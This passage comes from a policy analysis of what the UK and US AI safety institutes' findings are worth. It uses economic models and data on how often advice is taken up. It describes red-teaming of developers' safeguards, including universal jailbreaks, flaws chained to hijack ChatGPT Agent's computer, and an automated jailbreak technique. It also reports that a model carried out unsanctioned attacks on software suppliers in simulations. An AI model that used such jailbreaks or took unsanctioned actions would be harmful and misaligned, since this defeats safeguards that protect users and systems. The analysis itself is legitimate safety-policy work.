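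The model has a superior with formal authority and a subordinate who can only recommend. They choose among at least three projects that look alike at first, at least one of which would be a disaster. The superior gets B from her own favorite project and, on average, αB from the subordinate's favorite, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Doing nothing is worth zero.

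Suppose the subordinate has studied the projects and the superior hasn't. If the superior picks one herself, she risks the disaster, which in the model makes guessing worse than doing nothing. If she follows his recommendation, she expects to gain αB, which is more than zero. So she follows it, and the subordinate controls the decision even though she could overrule him.

Now let the superior learn the facts for herself with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. When she is informed, she takes her own favorite. When only he is informed, she takes his. Leaving out the cost of her own research, her expected payoff is:

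E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The right-hand term is the value to her of the powerless subordinate's knowledge. With B = 100, E = 0.2, e = 0.8 and α = 0.7, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 44.8. She would expect only 20 from her own research, assuming that she did no more of it without him.

The formula also shows when real authority fails. If the superior is likely to learn independently, so that E rises to 0.9, the subordinate's contribution drops from 44.8 to 5.6. If their interests rarely agree, so that α falls to 0.1, it drops to 6.4. The second figure is still too high, because the basic model assumes that the subordinate's favorite option never hurts the superior. If she instead gains B when his recommendation suits her, with probability α, and loses L when it doesn't, she should follow him only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L, which means α must be greater than L / (B + L). When the possible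 loss is three times the possible gain, she needs to be more than 75 percent sure that his recommendation suits her.

A minister is in many ways like the superior in this model. She has no time to test AI models herself, and Aghion and Tirole show that overloaded or hurried superiors check less and approve more without checking. Narayan, for example, relied on AISI's measurements in Parliament. The interests of minister and institute overlap only partly. A minister may worry about investment and relations with Washington, while testers may want credit for catching a danger, or may soften a warning to stay on good terms with a developer. The minister also has other sources of information, such as the intelligence services and the AI companies.

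However, a minister can't give an institute more authority than she has. She can secure government systems or propose a bill, but British law gives her no general power to stop the release of a model. That decision belongs to the developer, which usually knows its own model better than any outsider, so E is high, and makes money from the launch, so α may be low. The institute's real authority is therefore likely to be weakest over release, the decision its critics care about most. It should be stronger on questions where the developer knows less, such as how a model's skills compare with a threat that only people with security clearance can discuss.

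The model even supports an argument against giving an institute a veto. Suppose the subordinate can help his superior learn. If she learns enough to choose for herself, he gets on average only a share β of the benefit he would get from his favorite option. If she stays ignorant, he gets his favorite whenever he is informed, which happens with probability e. He therefore gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. If she cannot overrule him, helping her doesn't put his favorite at risk. By the same logic, a developer that distrusts the authorities will tell more to an institute that can't block its launch than to one that can. A law can compel disclosure instead, but officials have to know what to ask for.

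### Who would act differently?

Premise 3 is a claim about how particular people behave, so definitions of power or value can't settle it. The institutes' founders clearly expected it to be false of developers. According to techUK, the plan was for AISI's evaluations to give the companies data to inform their own decisions.

Customers could also act on findings. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that voluntary testing gives companies a financial reason to build trustworthy systems, because buyers can compare them. NIST has run voluntary tests of facial recognition software since 2017, ranking the algorithms developers submit by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. But buyers need the results before they choose. The American institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024,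 thirteen days after the full release, so the earliest customers chose without it.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and Britain's technology secretary said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Those governments may still do nothing with what they learn.

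British legislators hold more formal authority than anyone else in the country, since they could give AISI the powers it lacks. But AISI's findings can't change their votes if they never hear them, and they have had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director in September that a request it had made almost two months earlier had been confirmed only that week.

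Testing premise 3 requires looking at what each of these decision-makers did after receiving a finding. But Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates can mislead, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Superiors may also let small matters go and step in only on important ones. An institute could have nearly all its advice accepted and still have little influence if it had learned to recommend only what developers were already willing to do.

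## How often advice without power is followed

Uptake is the probability that a decision-maker acts on a finding that it is free to ignore. The test in the hardening example is worth £23.9 million to a department that hardens its systems after every alarm. Suppose instead that the department hardens after a fraction *u* of alarms and otherwise does nothing, as it would have done without the test. Its expected loss, in £ million, is then 26.1u + 50(1 − u), so the test is worth:

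50 − 26.1u − 50(1 − u) = 23.9u

At an uptake of 50 percent, the test is worth about 12. If it costs 2 to run, it is worth buying at any uptake above 8.4 percent, even if the department ignores nine alarms in ten. Evidence that governments and companies often disregard an institute therefore does not by itself show that the institute is worth less than it costs.

Only hardening that the alarm caused counts toward *u*. An official who welcomes a finding but does what she had already planned adds nothing to its value. This makes uptake hard to measure, because most published figures count agreement.

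### Why a free listener discounts advice

One reason to ignore an adviser is that he may want something different from you. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much of his advice is still believable. In its model, a sender knows the state of the world, and a receiver who doesn't know it chooses an action that affects them both. Sending a message doesn't itself change the sender's payoff, and nothing stops him from lying, so economists call his messages cheap talk.

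*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) uses an example in which the state *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *t* be how dangerous a model is, and let the action *a* be how strictly a minister responds. She wants *a* to equal *t*, and her loss is (a − t)². The institute wants her to be stricter by *b*, and its loss is (a − t − b)².

Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and the institute reports exact figures. If the minister took them at face value, an institute that measured 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the response it wants. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the institute would report 0.7. The exaggeration would keep growing in this way, so she can't rely on exact figures.

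The minister can rely on rough reports. Suppose the institute reports "low" when *t* is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An institute that measures exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so it has no preference. If it measures less than 0.3, it prefers the response to "low", and if it measures more, it prefers the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie.

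With more than two messages, the same condition must hold at every boundary. Each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, so *N* ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The table compares the minister's expected loss under the most informative set of messages with her expected loss without advice.

| Extra strictness the institute wants (b) | Number of messages | Reduction in the minister's expected loss |
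| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 5 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |

If the institute sends the same message whatever it finds, the minister learns nothing from it. When an institute leans toward caution, its messages cover wider ranges of risk as the risk rises, so its warnings are least precise when the danger is greatest. An institute that wants to stay on good terms with a developer may instead understate the danger, and a minister who suspects this will discount its reassurances more than its alarms.

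Sobel and Crawford proved the general result that the receiver (here, the minister) does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike, provided that they settle on the most informative equilibrium. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in one of the original proofs.) But there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the minister ignores everything and the institute therefore has no reason to tell her anything useful. So decision-makers can ignore even an institute that shares their aims. According to Sobel's notes, in the standard example even a small penalty for lying rules out babbling whenever a more informative equilibrium exists. Scientists who would lose their reputations by exaggerating face such a penalty.

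### Findings that the listener can check

Many of an institute's findings aren't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models with a line of models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the adviser can withhold information but can't lie. The results of these models are much more favorable to the adviser.

Suppose the institute still wants the minister to be stricter, but can now prove that a model is at least as dangerous as the institute claims. If the model has the highest possible level of danger, the institute will prove it. A minister who sees no such proof can rule out that level, so if the model is slightly less dangerous, the institute will want to prove that level too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level. In Sobel's notes, the only possible outcome is that the minister learns everything the institute knows, however large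 the institute's bias. If the institute could prove only that a model was *no more* dangerous than claimed, the proof would be of no use to it, because it wants the minister to be stricter.

Tests of AI models can provide useful evidence, but they prove danger much more easily than safety. If a tester gets a model to break into a network, that proves the model can do it. No number of failed attempts proves that it can't, since somebody may find a better prompt later. This helps an institute that is more cautious than its minister, but does little for one that leans toward the developers. The minister can also draw conclusions from an institute's silence only if they know it has a result. The developer may have refused access or allowed only a few days for testing.

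A listener who can check findings may be worth more to an institute than one who obeys them. In the hardening example, the test gains 29.6 from correct alarms and wastes 5.7 on false ones, for a net value of 23.9 if the department obeys every alarm. Suppose the department instead repeats the institute's demonstration and then heeds 90 percent of correct alarms but only 20 percent of false ones. The test and the check together are then worth 26.6 − 1.1 = 25.5, before the cost of checking. Freedom to ignore advice can thus be useful to a department that can tell good advice from bad, but one that heeded 10 percent of correct alarms and 60 percent of false ones would lose about 0.5 by having the test.

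How well a listener can check an institute's claims depends on who the listener is. A developer can test a reported trick against its own safeguards within minutes. A minister can watch a demonstration, but she has to trust someone else to explain what it means for the power grid. A foreign government without access to an unreleased model can't repeat the institute's test. Hardly anyone can check forecasts of what next year's models will do.

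### What officials do with evidence

The people in these models reason perfectly and have no other demands on their time. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied real officials in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy.

In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would help in their own town. They could then buy the result of a study of such a program with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to pay about $36 worth of tickets. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates toward it, giving bad news about as much weight as good news, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates.

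The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was too small. By Hjort and colleagues' rough calculation, a perfect reasoner would have given a Colombian study, relative to prior opinion, about eleven times as much weight as a much smaller Jamaican one. The officials gave it less than twice as much. An institute that spends a year making a test more reliable can't assume that ministers will give the result correspondingly more weight.

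The other experiment measured what mayors did. Researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on the evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Only 37.9 percent of those invited came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls. In towns whose mayors weren't invited, 31.7 percent of respondents reported using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the plausible effects range from roughly zero to 21 points.

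If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the rest, the session changed the policy of about 15 percent of those who would not otherwise have used reminders (10.3 out of 68.3). This is the closest this literature comes to directly measuring uptake as defined here. But the case was favorable, because the letters were cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and an organization the mayors trusted hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked equally well. The effect per invitation was only about 4 points, because most of the invited mayors did not attend.

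Uptake can be low even when officials have commissioned the evidence themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler demand for an unpaid traffic fine. The city had helped design the change and approved it, and adopting it would have cost very little. Two to six years later, the cities were using 27 percent of the changes.

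The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30 percent of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement, and 25 percent of those whose measured effect was negative. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third, but a difference that large could be due to chance.

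These figures show why an adoption rate can overstate uptake. Suppose the department in the hardening example hardened after 30 percent of alarms and 25 percent of clear results. Hardening after every clear result would leave it 43.9 worse off, because it would waste 51.3 on safe models and save only 7.4 on dangerous ones that the test had missed. At the 30 and 25 percent rates, the test would be worth 0.30 × 23.9 − 0.25 × 43.9 = −3.8, so the department would do better to leave its systems alone. A badly worded letter does much less damage than a needless security program, but in both cases the organization acts without paying much attention to the result.

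Cities were much more likely to adopt a change if they already sent the message. They adopted 14 of the 21 changes to existing letters or emails (67 percent), but only 6 of the 52 new messages (12 percent). Researchers and staff of such consultancies had predicted a gap of 11 points instead of 55. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned old and new messages to cities at random, but the gap was just as large between messages within the same city. Cities that didn't adopt a new message usually sent nothing, which suggests they had no routine for sending it and nobody whose job it was to create one.

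Staff turnover seemed to matter too. Cities adopted 33 percent of the changes when the official who had worked on the trial was still employed there, and 19 percent when that person had left. DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would help most. The employees pointed to leaders making adoption a priority, and put stronger evidence near the bottom.

If these rates carried over to the hardening example, a test whose alarms fed into an existing routine would be worth 0.67 × 23.9 = 16.0, and one that needed a new routine, with an uptake of 12 percent, would be worth 2.9. Even perfect information would be worth only 4.4 at that lower uptake. The comparison suggests that an institute could gain more by fitting its findings into existing routines than by improving its tests, although letters about parking fines are a weak guide to national security.

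### Public bodies that advise without deciding

Some older public bodies also investigate and make recommendations but cannot give orders. Their published success rates are high, but these depend partly on how success is defined.

Congress charges the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). By law, it can inspect wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, notes that the NTSB can't require anyone to carry out its recommendations. Some recipients must at least respond, including the federal pipeline safety agency, PHMSA, which acknowledges this legal duty in *NTSB Safety Recommendations*.

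NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists an acceptance rate of 80.5 percent for 1988 and 82.2 percent for 2008, and the rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 percent in the intervening years. A rate this steady is probably cumulative, which would hide a bad year. The board judges whether a response is acceptable, and its definitions include categories for recommendations overtaken by events or replaced by newer ones. It also tracks each recommendation until it is closed, which takes several years in most cases according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, so a rate for recent work depends heavily on how one counts recommendations that are still open.

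An outside count is less favorable to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Most of the board's aviation recommendations go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that over 25 years, nearly a quarter of the recommendations to the FAA had either ended in what the board called unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. That is still a respectable record for a body without power over the FAA. However, the board usually makes recommendations after an accident, when the public is paying attention and few people doubt that the danger is real. Even then, it can wait a long time for action. In July 2026, the NTSB complained that Congress had left for its summer recess without finishing a bill in response to the midair collision near Reagan National Airport, six months after the board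 had issued 50 recommendations on the accident.

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examines how the government spends money. The law gives its head the authority to audit every department and a right to the documents he needs. Between April 2019 and March 2025 the NAO made 1,716 recommendations in its studies of value for money. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the government accepted 96 percent of them at least in part and had implemented 69 percent, with most of the rest in progress. Accepting a recommendation is easy because the department can then take its time, whereas a department that rejects one may have to explain itself to the Committee of Public Accounts, which held 57 sessions with the NAO's support in 2025-26.

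The NAO also estimates the financial benefit of its work. *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (NAO, 2026) gives figures of £5.3 billion for 2024, or about £53 for every pound the office spent, and £2.6 billion for 2025, or £24 per pound. The office's influence probably didn't halve in a year. The totals vary because it records each benefit in the year it identifies it, even if the benefit built up over several earlier years.

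To calculate them, the NAO claims 100 percent of a benefit if the department would not otherwise have acted, 50 percent if its work encouraged a department that may already have intended to act, and 25 percent if it added momentum to work already under way. These weights are a sensible attempt to separate advice that changed what a department did from advice it already agreed with, but the choice between them can change a claim fourfold, and a panel of the NAO's own senior staff approves that choice. Departments confirm the underlying figures, and an outside auditor found the 2025 statement reasonable. But the Treasury did not agree to two of the claims, for £464 million and £171 million, together about a quarter of the 2025 total. Both concerned cuts to tax reliefs, and the Treasury objected that Parliament had made the change by law.

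Those two claims also need care because, when the government cuts a tax relief, the Treasury gains roughly what taxpayers lose. The sum therefore measures how much money moved and is a poor measure of how much better off the country is. A third large item, £443 million of fraud and error avoided in schemes to help with energy bills, is closer to a real saving, but it depends on the NAO's estimate of what the schemes would have lost if they had lost money to fraud and error at the same rate as the pandemic schemes. All the totals come from a search for benefits, so bad advice that a department followed would not appear in them.

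The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, published no comparable rate. Its governing board of six senators and six representatives could subpoena witnesses and documents, although the staff relied mainly on panels of outside experts. OTA set out options and avoided recommending one, so Congress had no recommendation to accept or reject. Its supporters collected examples of laws and budgets that it had influenced, a method that finds only successes. Congressional committees requested most of its studies, so somebody in Congress usually wanted the results. Critics complained that the studies took too long and sometimes arrived after the vote.

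In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, saving about $20 million a year. The decision suggests that the majority valued the office's advice at less than that, but it doesn't show what the advice was worth to the public. An adviser has to be useful to the people who control its budget as well as right, and members of Congress could also have wanted to be rid of reports that made their favorite projects harder to defend.

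### What raises uptake, and what AI institutes have

The most important difference between these bodies and the AI institutes is that all three had legal means of obtaining evidence. AISI and CAISI need developers' goodwill to see the next model, whereas an auditor can see next year's accounts without the department's goodwill. The success rates of the NTSB and the NAO are therefore better read as an optimistic upper range for the institutes than as a forecast.

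The institutes do well at getting developers, at least, to act on findings they can check. A company that doubts a report of a weak safeguard can try the attack itself. Its interests are also similar to the institute's, since few companies want customers to get around their safeguards, and it already has engineers who repair them. Based on the evidence, uptake should be high when advice is inexpensive to follow, both sides have similar interests, and the recipient already has a routine for acting on it. Government departments that already patch their computer systems also meet these conditions. The conditions are missing for advice to delay a launch, which would be expensive to follow and which the company would want to be wrong.

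AISI gets much more attention from Downing Street than from Parliament, and CAISI may gain leaders' attention by moving closer to the White House. But CAISI has changed directors rapidly, which is a bad sign because the American cities adopted a change much less often after their contact had left.

Developers have no duty to respond comparable to the pipeline agency's. Neither institute publishes a list of its recommendations with the response to each, so outsiders cannot calculate even the flattering kind of acceptance rate that the NTSB reports. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a recommendation describes a way to break a safeguard still in use, but developers could be required to reply confidentially. This requirement would fall well short of regulatory power because developers could still reject the recommendation.

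## Decisions that others already take with the findings

Developers have no duty to respond to the institutes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. On 12 September 2025, each published an account of weaknesses that AISI and CAISI had found in its products and the repairs it had made. These accounts are evidence that the findings affect at least small technical decisions. There is less evidence about bigger decisions, and about people outside the companies.

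### Repairs by developers

A company gives the testers access to a safeguard, often with extra tools and documents. The testers look for a way around it and write up whatever works. The company's engineers try the attack themselves, decide how serious it is and change the safeguard. The testers then start again on the new version.

AISI went through this cycle with OpenAI from May to August 2025, testing safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that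 get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. But developing one now triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

CAISI's best-known finding was a pair of security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team at first thought that the product's design made the flaws harmless, but later combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

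Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reports that it patched some of the weaknesses they found one at a time, but that one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to deal with a whole class of attacks. That finding was probably worth more than the others, because a new design can also stop variations that nobody has tried yet.

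Both companies want to look cooperative, so their praise for the institutes is weak evidence. Their descriptions of specific flaws and fixes are stronger evidence, because a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product. Neither company mentions a criminal having exploited any of these flaws, so it is hard to tell how much harm the fixes prevented.

The British government's figures are less specific. AISI's director wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities" (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). In March 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that companies had addressed "a large number" of them before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). DSIT's annual report counts the models that AISI has tested and lists the publication of a report on AI trends as a key achievement. These measure the institute's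 activity, and a count of repairs would be a better measure of its value. That count would still need careful interpretation because people count vulnerabilities in very different ways, and Beaumont also mentions a separate exercise on AI agents that found 62,000.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the later model's, a 40-fold difference. The comparison covers only two models and only requests about biological misuse, and the earlier model was broken with a technique that was already public. The difference is therefore not a measure of what AISI has achieved, though ministers could easily mistake it for one.

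The same report shows that progress has been uneven. With one model, a tester needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for another kind of request. Safeguards don't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable, since a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that the effort a company puts into its defenses matters most. AISI's reports may have prompted some of that effort or made it more effective, but the 40-fold figure can't separate their contribution from the company's own work.

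Engineers changed safeguards after the tests, so the findings affected the releases that customers received. Neither company's account mentions postponing a launch because of a finding, and OpenAI says it did not tie its work with AISI to any one launch. When more companies agreed to share models with the American government in May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect the timing. A company might never disclose a delay of a week, but the public record of quick repairs and no known delays fits the pattern in the research on uptake.

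### A government that can apply pressure

A testing unit can also gain influence by reporting to a government that is willing to pressure companies. The United States moved in this direction in June 2026, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register. The order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies, gave them 60 days to set up two things.

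They had to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is above the threshold and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

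The order's 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, so the public could get it even later. Summaries often get this slightly wrong. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, for example, describes the period as the 30 days before a model's general release. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says an earlier draft allowed 90 days and calls the reduction a minor win for the industry.

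The order gave CAISI little to do. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are above the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies designing the process must consult NIST, CAISI's parent, but the order does not name CAISI. If the NSA runs good tests of its own, it will need CAISI's tests less, just as the informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model needs her subordinate less.

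The framework's formal terms are weak. The order rules out a mandatory license for releasing a model. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. But the government could also use other laws, and it used one ten days after the president signed the order.

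On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials two days later with a report that its researchers had got around some of Fable's safeguards, and at least five other companies called too. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed, and the government imposed export controls that evening.

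*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called this use of export controls unprecedented. The controls required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this "a fragile truce".

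The two sides disagree about whether the danger was real. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents. Officials complained more about Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of not taking the problem seriously, while a source close to Anthropic said that the company was given no details in the first call and was told to take the model down within 90 minutes. Officials also faulted Anthropic for launching before the new review system existed, according to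 The Decoder. The order had given agencies until August to build it.

CAISI had little to do with the decision, as far as anyone has reported. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody objected. The government changed its mind because of a finding from Amazon. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request. An official reportedly said that the NSA had verified the results, but the source for this is We Got This Covered, an entertainment site.

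According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the improved safeguards after the shutdown and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this. The assessment may have helped to get the controls lifted, but so may Anthropic's new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, or the company's promise to give the government earlier access to future models.

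If CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, its opinion would have been most useful on 12 June, before the government acted. Under the formulas for the value of information, a result that prevents an unnecessary shutdown can be worth as much as one that reveals a danger. Anthropic's customers lost a product for more than two weeks, which a trusted assessment within hours might have prevented. But the assessment would not have swayed an official whose real complaint was that Anthropic had been dismissive.

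The episode made the voluntary framework more binding in practice than it is on paper. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios, and an administration official said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each developer had previously chosen its own partners for early access. Relaying the report, Quartz (2026) said that a new program called Gold Eagle would require developers to get Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

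If these reports are right, a measurement of a new model's hacking ability can now determine who gets the model and when, even though the testers have no power over anyone. That makes accurate testing more valuable in Washington, and errors more harmful. But CAISI may not run the tests used for these decisions. Anthropic has promised early access, staff and computing power to "designated government partners", which could mean CAISI, the NSA or both. Because CAISI keeps most of its results confidential, outsiders know of hardly any decisions those results influenced.

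### Cyber defenders, regulators and buyers

Agencies that defend computer networks are in a similar position to the department in the hardening example. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defense science agencies work closely with the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Narayan told Parliament that AISI shares what it learns with departments to help them manage risks to critical infrastructure, and Beaumont describes exercises and briefings for national security officials. So the findings reach people who could use them, but none of these sources names a system that anyone secured, or secured sooner, because of a finding.

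For defenders, the main benefit of early testing is time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. If a new closed model has a dangerous hacking skill and its safeguards hold, attackers have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which takes four to seven months by AISI's measurements. Testing the model 30 days before release would then lengthen the defenders' notice by 14 to 25 percent. If the safeguards fail on the first day, those 30 days are all the notice defenders get. Early access is therefore most valuable for models with weak safeguards, whose developers may be the least eager to offer it.

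There is much less evidence that industry regulators use the findings, although the British government relies on these regulators to deal with most AI systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s factsheet lists AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts as recipients of its results, but not regulators. This omission is strange because regulators have the legal powers that AISI lacks. If a financial regulator knew that a model's safeguards against fraud were easy to break, it could tell banks not to rely on that model.

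Buyers have the same problem. The AI Security Institute found that one recent model took about ten times as much expert effort to break as another, for the same kind of request. A hospital or bank choosing between the two would want to know which was which, but the report calls them Provider 1 and Provider 2. Its stated purpose is to show trends, not to compare developers. In Blackwell's terms, removing the names garbles the result. The result then loses nearly all its value to a buyer, though it is still just as useful to a minister who wants to know whether safeguards in general are improving.

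AISI names models in some of its other work. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A company about to give an AI agent access to its code could respond to that finding by choosing another model or restricting what the agent could do. Some companies may have done so, but there would be no public record unless they announced it.

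### What would have happened anyway

Even when everyone agrees that a developer repaired a weakness, the institute may have contributed little. If the developer would have found the weakness the next day, the institute's finding brought the repair forward by one day. If the developer already knew about the weakness and was ignoring it, the finding may have made the problem harder to dismiss. The institute deserves credit for the full value of the repair only if nobody else would have found the weakness before an attacker did.

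The value of an institute's report depends on how soon someone else would have reported the same weakness. Suppose a weakness in a product causes £20,000 of expected harm each day until it is repaired, and the developer will repair it as soon as anyone reports it. If, without the institute, there is a constant 2 percent chance each day that someone else reports it, the average wait is 50 days (1 divided by 0.02), so the institute's report saves £1 million. If the daily chance is 50 percent, the average wait is two days and the report saves £40,000, one twenty-fifth as much.

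An institute's credibility adds value by making decision-makers more likely to act on a finding. Suppose the department in the hardening example gets its alarms from a developer's own test, which is as accurate as the institute's, and acts on half of them. If the institute's confirmation raises that share to 60 percent without making the alarms more accurate, the confirmation is worth 0.1 × £23.9 million, or about £2.4 million. That could easily pay for a test, but it is a tenth of what the institute could claim if the department would otherwise have had no warning.

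Many people outside the institutes also look for weaknesses in developers' systems. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards in addition to AISI's work. Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. It says these programs produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle and complex attacks. Amazon's researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards without help from an institute.

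The institutes also had unusual advantages in their tests. OpenAI let AISI see the reasoning of its internal monitoring systems and turned off the bans that would have stopped an ordinary user. This helped AISI find weaknesses quickly, but some of them would have been much harder for a criminal to discover. Such weaknesses cause less expected harm per day in the calculation above, so finding them early is worth less. They could become more dangerous if attackers get better tools.

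The best public evidence that an institute found something others had missed comes from early 2026. By January, testers of one of Anthropic's defenses had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Other researchers might have invented something similar within months, but nobody can say that developers were about to find it by continuing their existing testing.

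CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent also looks hard to replace, because it took expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI. But CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. As models get better at this work, more people will be able to do it, so others should report weaknesses sooner, on average. Attackers should also find them sooner, which makes each day of delay more harmful. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether developers or criminals make better use of the new models.

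Companies already hold most of the records that would help show how much an institute's findings add to their own. Each report of a weakness has a date, so a developer could compare the institute's list with its own and count the overlap. Suppose the institute finds 24 weaknesses and the developer's team, working separately on the same version, finds 60. If 18 appear on both lists, the institute found six that the developer had missed.

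The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses exist. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The developer's team found 60 weaknesses, including 18 of the institute's 24, or 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of all weaknesses, there are 60 / 0.75 = 80. The two teams together found 66, so about 14 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones.

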